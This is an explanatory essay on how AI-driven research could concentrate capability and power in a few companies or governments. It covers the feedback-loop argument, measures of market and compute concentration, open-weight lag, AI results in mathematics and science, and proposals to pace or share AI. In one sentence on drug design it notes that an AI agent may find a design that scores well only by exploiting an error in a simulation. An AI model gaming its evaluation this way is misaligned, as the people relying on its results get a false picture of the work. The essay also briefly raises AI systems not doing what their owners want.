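# Concentration of capability from AI-driven science, and proposals to pace and share it

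## The argument and the terms it needs

Capability concentration is a state in which a few actors control most of the ability to do advanced research and other skilled work with AI. It is a concern because AI systems now do part of the work of scientists and engineers, including the engineers who build AI. A company whose AI helps to design a better AI may get far ahead of its rivals, and the people who run it may end up with economic and political power that nobody else can check. Proposals to address this would either slow the growth of AI capabilities by agreement or spread access to AI, the income from it, or a say in decisions about it.

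### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a frontier company is one that trains such models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into an output. The weights start as random numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the program predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as a programming problem that comes with tests, and adjust the weights again to favour whatever led to a right answer.

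Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Running matters as much as training here. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Most American frontier companies keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own projects, whether or not the public can use it. It allows a company to do research for months with a model that no customer has used.

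Three companies lead in AI as of December 2026: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, formerly xAI) also train large general models. *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covers Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their best models. Nearly all of these developers depend on the same few chip makers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Google designs its own chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese alternative.

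### What an agent does when it does research

On its own, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is a model together with software that acts on that text. When the model writes a command, the software runs it on a computer and adds the result to what the model reads next. In a research task, the model generally writes a plan and some code, the software runs the code, and the model reads the error message or measurement and writes a revised version. This cycle repeats until a test passes or the budget runs out.

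Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment that applied the cycle to an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's result is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Problems with an automatic score are also about the easiest kind for an agent, and a lot of research has no such score.

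OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The share of tasks of that length that agents finished without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

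### Why copying differs from hiring

The world has about ten million working researchers. Each took decades to grow up and train, and a laboratory that hires one takes that person away from another employer. But the owner of a trained AI model can run ten thousand copies of it, given enough chips. Every copy starts with the same skills, and an improvement to the model's weights upgrades all of them at once.

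A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model a company could run on the chips that trained it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the finished model takes about two. Suppose a company spends three months training a model on 15 trillion tokens. In the next three months, the same chips could process three times as many tokens, 45 trillion, or nearly six million a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is more than 100,000 copies running at once. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number could easily be ten times smaller, but the copies would still outnumber any AI company's research staff.

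The growth rate of AI copies matters more than their starting number. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of compute could run about ten times as many copies at a given level of ability as it could a year before. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies by 25 each year. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year, so the AI growth rate is about 600 times as high. Instead of running more copies, the owner can use the same resources to run fewer, smarter models or to let each one think for longer.

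None of this makes 100,000 copies equivalent to 100,000 scientists. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and copies of one model presumably share its blind spots. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but this figure measures running time, not the quality of the work. Experiments also need chips, so running the copies uses compute that could otherwise test their ideas. This dependence on chips matters for concentration because whoever owns the chips also owns the labour, and cannot lose it to a competitor who offers better pay.

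### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument for expecting concentration goes as follows.

1. **AI speeds up research.** Agents take over enough of the work that a field with access to them advances faster than it would with people alone.
2. **Research on AI feeds back into AI.** Better systems do more of the research that produces still better systems. Recursive self-improvement is this loop running repeatedly. A software intelligence explosion is the case in which better algorithms alone make progress accelerate, with the stock of chips held fixed.
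3. **A lead therefore grows.** The first company into the loop improves faster than those still outside it.
4. **The leader can keep the gains to itself.** Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the actor that first had it to others, is slow enough or weak enough that followers do not catch up.
5. **Capability converts into power.** An actor with far better AI can turn it into wealth, military strength or political control.

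*Conclusion:* a few actors, perhaps only one, could gain dominance that lasts.

The lead in premise 3 can be measured in two ways. Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the capability gap is the difference between their levels now. If progress speeds up, the gap can widen while lead time stays fixed at three months, because more happens in those months than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about economies, where a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating, even when every economy follows the same path.

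All five premises are empirical, but they rest on very different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check premise 1 against the record of recent science. Premise 2 is also measurable, but mostly inside a handful of companies that choose what to publish. Premise 3 depends on how much each round of research yields compared with the round before, and there is much less evidence about that. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that an AI-driven software loop would drive accelerating progress at roughly even. Premise 4 depends partly on what people decide, since a company can release a model and a government can make it do so. Premise 5 can be judged only from history and forecasts, because nobody has yet held a lead that large.

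The conclusion weakens if any premise fails, and all five may be unlikely to hold together even if each looks likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold should give all five about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rates the problem among the most pressing in the world but lists several ordinary ways the premises could fail. The feedback loop may fizzle and let laggards catch up. Progress may come to depend less on expensive pre-training, so that more companies reach the frontier. Commercial competition may keep strong models available to customers. Voters, courts and the press have power now and will try to keep it.

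In one respect, multiplying the five numbers gives too low a result, because the conclusion could be reached without the whole chain. 80,000 Hours also describes a route that needs no runaway lead, in which a small group uses a large AI workforce to do something that would previously have required persuading a great many people to take part. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Even if premise 3 were false, this route would remain open to every company or government with enough compute, though several of them might then hold one another in check.

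### Where the idea comes from

The core of the first two premises comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that this would be the last invention people need ever make. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in an essay on the singularity, quotes Good more fully, including his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In this passage, Good writes only of "man" and the machine and does not discuss which people would own it.

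Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but many later writers questioned this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the claim as a problem about returns on reinvestment, asking how much further improvement a mind gets back when it spends its effort on improving minds. If each round yields less improvement than the last, the process peters out.

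Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added competition between projects to the argument. A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources would let it completely dominate the world. Whether any project gets one depends on how long the leap from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes, compared with the gap between projects. A leader six months ahead would finish a two-week leap before the runner-up started it, but if the leap took ten years, several projects would probably be going through it at once. This is an early form of premise 3, and it is why lead time became a subject of debate.

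In March 2025, when AI agents were already doing short research tasks, MacAskill and Moorhouse widened the question from AI research to technology in general. On their model, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century's worth of technological progress into a decade. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grew ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matched human researchers. They granted that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold many fields back, but still thought a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. More important for the argument here, they separated two dangers that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. AI systems may not do what their owners want, and if they do, the owners may use them to take over. A leader with a temporary advantage could buy up critical minerals and sites for power plants, file patents on an unprecedented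 scale or shape regulation in its own favour, until rivals had practically no chance of catching up.

### Two families of response

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training of more capable models. Either would act mainly on premises 2 and 3, by holding back the loop. Pacing has support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They said competitive pressure would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the tools ready and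 did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Benefit sharing is any arrangement that gives people outside the leading companies or countries access to AI, income from it or a say over it. It targets premises 4 and 5 rather than the speed of research. The two families can conflict. An agreement that slows every company equally may leave today's leader in front for as long as it lasts. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap, but it also means no one can slow the model's use later.

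The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, in a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) quotes, proposed a way to combine pacing with sharing. Howard would rather open up self-improving AI than slow it down, but argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The frontier would then stop advancing while others caught up. However, this would give unvetted people the strongest model in the world, which those who want pacing because they fear misuse would find hard to accept.

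## What capability concentration is and how it is measured

Capability is concentrated when few actors control most of it. An actor is any body that makes decisions as a unit, such as a company, a government or a small group inside either. Controlling a capability means deciding who may use it, for what and at what price, and being able to take it away. Capability includes work that an actor could do with its models and chips, even if it doesn't sell that work to anyone. There is no agreed cut-off for "few" or "most", so concentration is a matter of degree.

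### Sales, wealth and political power

Market concentration measures shares of sales, which can understate or overstate a company's capability relative to its rivals. A company that kept the world's best model for its own research would have no market share. Another might win nearly all the customers with a model that a dozen rivals could match, perhaps because it comes with office software that customers already have.

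Capability concentration is distinct from wealth inequality. If a government taxed an AI monopoly at 90% and gave the proceeds to its citizens, incomes would become more equal, but the monopoly would still control as much research ability. Equal access to AI would not guarantee equal wealth either. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that even if many actors can use AI to analyse the same public knowledge, most of the benefit goes to those with the most capital, because they are best able to act on that knowledge.

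Political power needs a separate definition because Premise 5 of the argument for concentration is that capability converts into power, and a definition of capability that included power would make this premise true by wording alone. Many definitions mix the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a single category for concentrated power, concentrated resources, ownership of AI and unequal benefits, so an expert who rated that category as serious might have been worried about any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between access, influence and harm. It accepts that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate authority, but holds that anyone who predicts catastrophe from this must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why corrective mechanisms fail.

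### Using, owning and building

The use of a model, its ownership and the ability to build a better one can each be concentrated in a few hands, independently of the others. Users give the model work and get results back. The owner holds the weights and decides who else gets access. Building a better model takes researchers, training data, many failed experiments and the chips to run them on.

Many people use a closed model such as Claude, but only one company owns it and has the means to build a successor. When Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026, anyone with enough chips got something close to ownership. But the download did not include Moonshot's staff, data or computers, so the ability to build a successor hardly spread. Conversely, if six governments each trained a secret model, many actors could build models but almost nobody could use them.

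Who benefits from AI today depends mostly on who uses it. The ability to build AI is the most important factor in whether a lead grows, because the feedback loop in premise 2 depends on that ability.

### An index of market shares

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market:

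40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The biggest firm here has four times the share of the smallest but adds sixteen times as many points. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

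Suppose the largest firm's best model is one month ahead of its rivals' models, and the index is 3,000. The index would still be 3,000 if that model were two years ahead but customers had not switched yet, or if the smallest firm had an unreleased model that could do the work of a thousand engineers. The formula uses only market shares, so lead time and unreleased models cannot affect the result.

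The index is still useful for comparing parts of an industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to each layer of the AI supply chain, using data as of July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% | 4,174 |
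| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

One firm also supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no index for them, but the square of 86 alone is about 7,400. Further up the supply chain, China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu argues that the danger is a cut in supply, not a higher price.

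Akimitsu concludes that public debate concentrates on the least concentrated layer, the model developers. This conclusion may partly reflect how the paper measures model use. The shares come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models, and its customers are probably more willing to switch than most. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and don't separate advanced research from routine requests. The result also changes when models are grouped by their developers' home country instead of by firm. Frontier models then have a concentration score of about 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 for 2023, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. Nearly all of that concentration is in the United States and China.

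Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, counted business relationships instead of sales. They used a language model to extract supply deals, investments, partnerships and other links from more than 13,000 public documents, and built a network of about 9,700 organisations. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated layer on all their measures, followed by models. The best-connected tenth of hardware companies had about 86% of the links.

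They also concluded that concentration is rising even as more companies join, but their evidence is mixed. Two measures of inequality between companies rose, but so did the number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI, which points to less concentration. Growth in the number of small firms could produce both results. Public documents also leave out private deals, and the search began with 36 large model developers, so it best covers the companies connected to them.

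### Shares of compute and capital

A company's share of compute measures its capability more closely than its share of sales does, because it can use its chips for research without selling anything. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

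AI developers often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In December 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough. DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI.

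According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems such as the one that chooses posts for an Instagram feed. The measured concentration of compute therefore depends on how the market is defined. If the market includes only the five developers, the estimates above give an HHI of about 2,200. If it includes all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation worldwide, the five contribute only about 325 points to the HHI. The narrower definition is better for frontier research, but it leaves out the chips that Google or Meta could move from advertising to research.

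The leading companies' share of world compute may soon rise. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The cost of chips and data centres would probably slow them down before then. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the two companies had taken over most existing compute, continuing to quadruple their own would require that spending to more than double every year.

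Chips and capital are imperfect proxies for capability. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, agreed to rent a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from xAI (now SpaceXAI), a direct competitor. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. Compute figures also leave out the quality of a company's algorithms and staff, and Epoch AI converts between chips using their peak speeds, which real workloads seldom reach.

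### Lead time and the lag of open-weight models

The leading companies' public models have similar test scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. These differences in score do not convert directly into how many months one model is ahead of another.

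The lag of open-weight models can be measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score, then counts the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, or about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

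Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months for general capability since January 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions or choose methods that happen to do well on them.

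It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the narrowest gap around January 2025. The two used different tests, and DeepSeek released its strong R1 model between those dates. All of these figures compare public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

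### The gap between universities and industry

Universities used to build some of the most important AI models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If that half were divided among 5,000 researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, each would have had the equivalent of about 170 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

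The US government has tried to narrow this gap. Its pilot for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 teams of researchers and teachers in two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Anthropic's rental deal with xAI was worth about 400 times as much per year. Use of shared facilities can also be concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of American research universities got about three quarters of the computing time on national resources.

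How much computing power matters depends on the kind of research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power generally produced more advanced models and were more likely to be accepted at leading venues. But the title of *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) indicates that extra chips do not guarantee influential work. Academics with only a few GPUs can still have important ideas, but they usually need a company's help to test them at full scale.

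Outsiders also have less and less information for checking what companies do. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size for several of their largest systems. This makes every estimate of concentration in building models less reliable.

### Two hard cases

Measuring capability concentration requires knowing whether users have an alternative that the owner does not control, as well as how many users there are. If everyone on Earth used one company's AI and no comparable system existed, the benefits might be enormous, but a handful of managers could raise the price, forbid a field of research or reserve a better version for their own staff. Capability would be almost completely concentrated by the definition above. OpenAI's position is much weaker. Its products have around one billion users, but those users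 can move to Claude, Gemini or Kimi and get similar results.

In the second case, five equally strong companies compete fiercely, but all buy their chips from one maker. The five companies hold today's capability, since the chip maker does not have their models or staff and the chips it has already delivered will go on working. But the chip maker has considerable control over the ability to build, because it can decide which of them gets to train a larger model next year. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes the similar point that customers may see several competing models that all depend on the same cloud company. A cloud company can act faster than a chip maker because it still owns the machines and could switch them off.

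Nvidia also depends on its customers. Four or five of them account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so Nvidia would lose a lot by cutting one off. Google also has its own chips, which let it and those who rent them depend less on Nvidia. The second case therefore involves real concentration, but even a 100% market share would overstate a chip maker's power over its customers.

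### Do short lags mean that capability has already spread?

There is a good case that open-weight models limit the concentration of capability. If anyone can download a model that is three months behind the best public one, no company's lead in public models lasts long. Programmers are already switching. Akimitsu found that models from Chinese developers, most of which have open weights, accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Models that trail the frontier can also do very skilled work, and an attacker has little need for a better closed one. Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

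This is strong evidence about the use of models, but much weaker evidence about the ability to build them. Only a few developers train open-weight models near the frontier, and everyone else's access depends on those developers continuing to publish them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, also points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If the most valuable task is AI research, the company that can do it three months earlier may use those months to build the next model.

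Even the use of freely downloadable models is limited by computing resources. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Holding one copy would take 35 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs. That academic can rent access by the hour, but few universities could afford to run thousands of copies on a research problem, as a frontier company can.

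## How much AI speeds up science, and who gets the results

Running thousands of copies of a model on a research problem gives the model's owner an advantage only if the copies make discoveries faster than people would. They now do so in mathematics, where a proof needs no equipment. In medicine and materials science, slow and expensive experiments limit what the copies can achieve. The power an owner gains from faster research also depends on whether it publishes its discoveries, sells them or keeps them secret.

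### The "century in a decade" estimate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Their definition of technological progress includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as new machines. A century's worth is what people would achieve by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past hundred years.

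MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of AI research labour at about 25-fold a year. Most of that growth came from falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a standard knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. They allow for a slowdown, expecting training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop them. Even then, AI research labour would grow at least 12-fold a year over the decade.

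AI adds little to the world's total research effort until it does a noticeable share of the work, and then the total rises sharply. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and that amount grows 25-fold each year. AI would do about a quarter as much research as people after one year and about six times as much after two. Total research effort would rise by less than a third in the first year and more than fivefold in the second.

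More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research effort has had to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress steady. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year, which makes the effort about 50 times as large after a century. Making the same century of progress in a decade means going ten times as fast at every point, which takes at least ten times the effort, so effort would have to rise about 500-fold. If researchers often duplicated one another's work, so that four times as many people worked only twice as fast, it would have to rise about 5,000-fold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI labour could grow a millionfold in the decade after it overtakes human researchers, even if AI improved at half its current rate.

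MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of AI labour could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing their conclusion. Their assumption that research is limited by a shortage of labour is weaker. Suppose a project spends 70% of its time on reading, thinking and coding, and 30% on waiting for experiments. If AI reduced the 70% to nothing, the project would finish 3.3 times as fast, and more AI labour would not speed it up further. For a tenfold speed-up, the experiments would have to take no more than a tenth of the project's original time, either because they ran faster or because AI found ways to need fewer of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expected AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development.

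### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, one count for 2026 shows far more than a tenfold speed-up. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts the solutions. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in six months, during a wave of results from AI systems and people working with them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Problems on this list were solved at more than sixty times the average rate for that earlier period.

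Ranking by mentions favours famous problems, which AI companies have the most to gain from solving, so the rate for ordinary research questions may have risen much less. The list is also fixed, and at the same pace the remaining 68 problems would last about a year. However, djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results are not just lucky counterexamples.

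According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 papers on 372 of them. It listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, which could easily be less than a mathematician's salary for a few weeks.

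### Who owned the models, and who could check the proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, holds that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result one mathematician had considered "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with internal Claude models that nobody outside Anthropic could use.

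Outsiders could still check the proof, because it was written as 17 million lines of Lean. In this language, every step of a proof is explicit, and a small program rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but the statement can be short even when the proof is very long. The statement of OpenAI's 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

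The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also came from OpenAI on 6 October, with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns problems such as finding the best way to split a network in two, for which computers usually find only an approximate answer. It implies that for many such problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. That is evidence against the view that AI only recombines known techniques.

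The third case is matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, including when they run AI models. The time needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows as n raised to some exponent, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to find the lowest possible one. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) traces the record exponent from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.371339 in 2024, and as of August 2026 it found no sign of acceleration. In October OpenAI published a much faster method, which outside researchers then re-proved. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result is also formalised in Lean.

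All three results came from two companies, but no one needed either company's permission to check them, and no one will need it to build on them. The advantage of having an unreleased model can also be brief. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, reports that the company used an internal version of Astra to solve ten long-standing problems, with about $2,000 worth of tokens. By October anyone could pay to use GPT-6 Astra.

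### Physics, software and optimisation

Theoretical physics also consists largely of calculation, which a public model already does very well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. The testers initially marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were well defined, though, and a physicist still had to decide what was worth calculating. A correct calculation also doesn't show whether the theory behind it describes nature.

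For other fields, *How much has discovery accelerated?* searches public records for a change of pace in 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had six reported in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The harm from such flaws rose much less. Disclosures of new flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%.

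The same analysis found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where the goal is to improve a score rather than prove a theorem. Stockfish, a leading chess program, kept improving at about its usual rate. This is puzzling, since a program can score a chess engine as automatically as Lean can check a proof. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these tasks, that the tasks may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret. One of its examples, the matrix multiplication record, was broken within three months. Even so, automatic checking alone is probably not enough to speed up a field.

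### Experiments, trials and equipment

Most science depends on tests that computers cannot run. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as new hypotheses become almost free to produce, the laboratories needed to test them become the scarce resource. They work at Google DeepMind, which sells AI for science and so has little reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

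Drug development is the clearest example. The cost of developing an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years despite great improvements in computing and laboratory screening. One widely used estimate of that cost is $2.6 billion. After finding a promising molecule, researchers must test it in the laboratory and then in several rounds of trials on people, which can take ten years. If AI cut the time needed to find the molecule from three years to a day, the whole process would still take about ten years instead of thirteen.

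Trials also need volunteers, and many already run late or stop early for lack of them. AI could make this worse by designing treatments for narrower groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer suitable people to recruit. Existing medical records can't replace trials, because they show which treatments and outcomes occurred together but not reliably what caused what. Simulations can rule out bad ideas cheaply, but they simplify the real process, and an AI agent may find a design that scores well only because of an error in the simulation.

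Materials science has a similar backlog. AI has predicted millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories have to make and measure a material to learn whether it is useful. In particle physics, testing a theory may require a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which took years to build and which thousands of physicists already want to use.

There are two good replies to this pessimism. Testing can become cheaper, as genome sequencing did when its cost fell by several orders of magnitude. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes "self-driving laboratories", in which robots carry out experiments planned by AI, though these are still at an early stage. AI can also choose better candidates to test. If one drug in ten now passes its trials and better selection raised that to one in five, the same number of trials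 would produce twice as many drugs. Neither change would bring medicine close to a tenfold speed-up soon. But experiments that are necessary today may not always be. Finding a protein's shape once took years of laboratory work, and AlphaFold can now predict it from the protein's chemical sequence.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

AI could speed up research while leaving large parts of it untouched. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with an almost 5% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists working on related questions. A likely reason is that AI works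 best where data is already plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established subjects.

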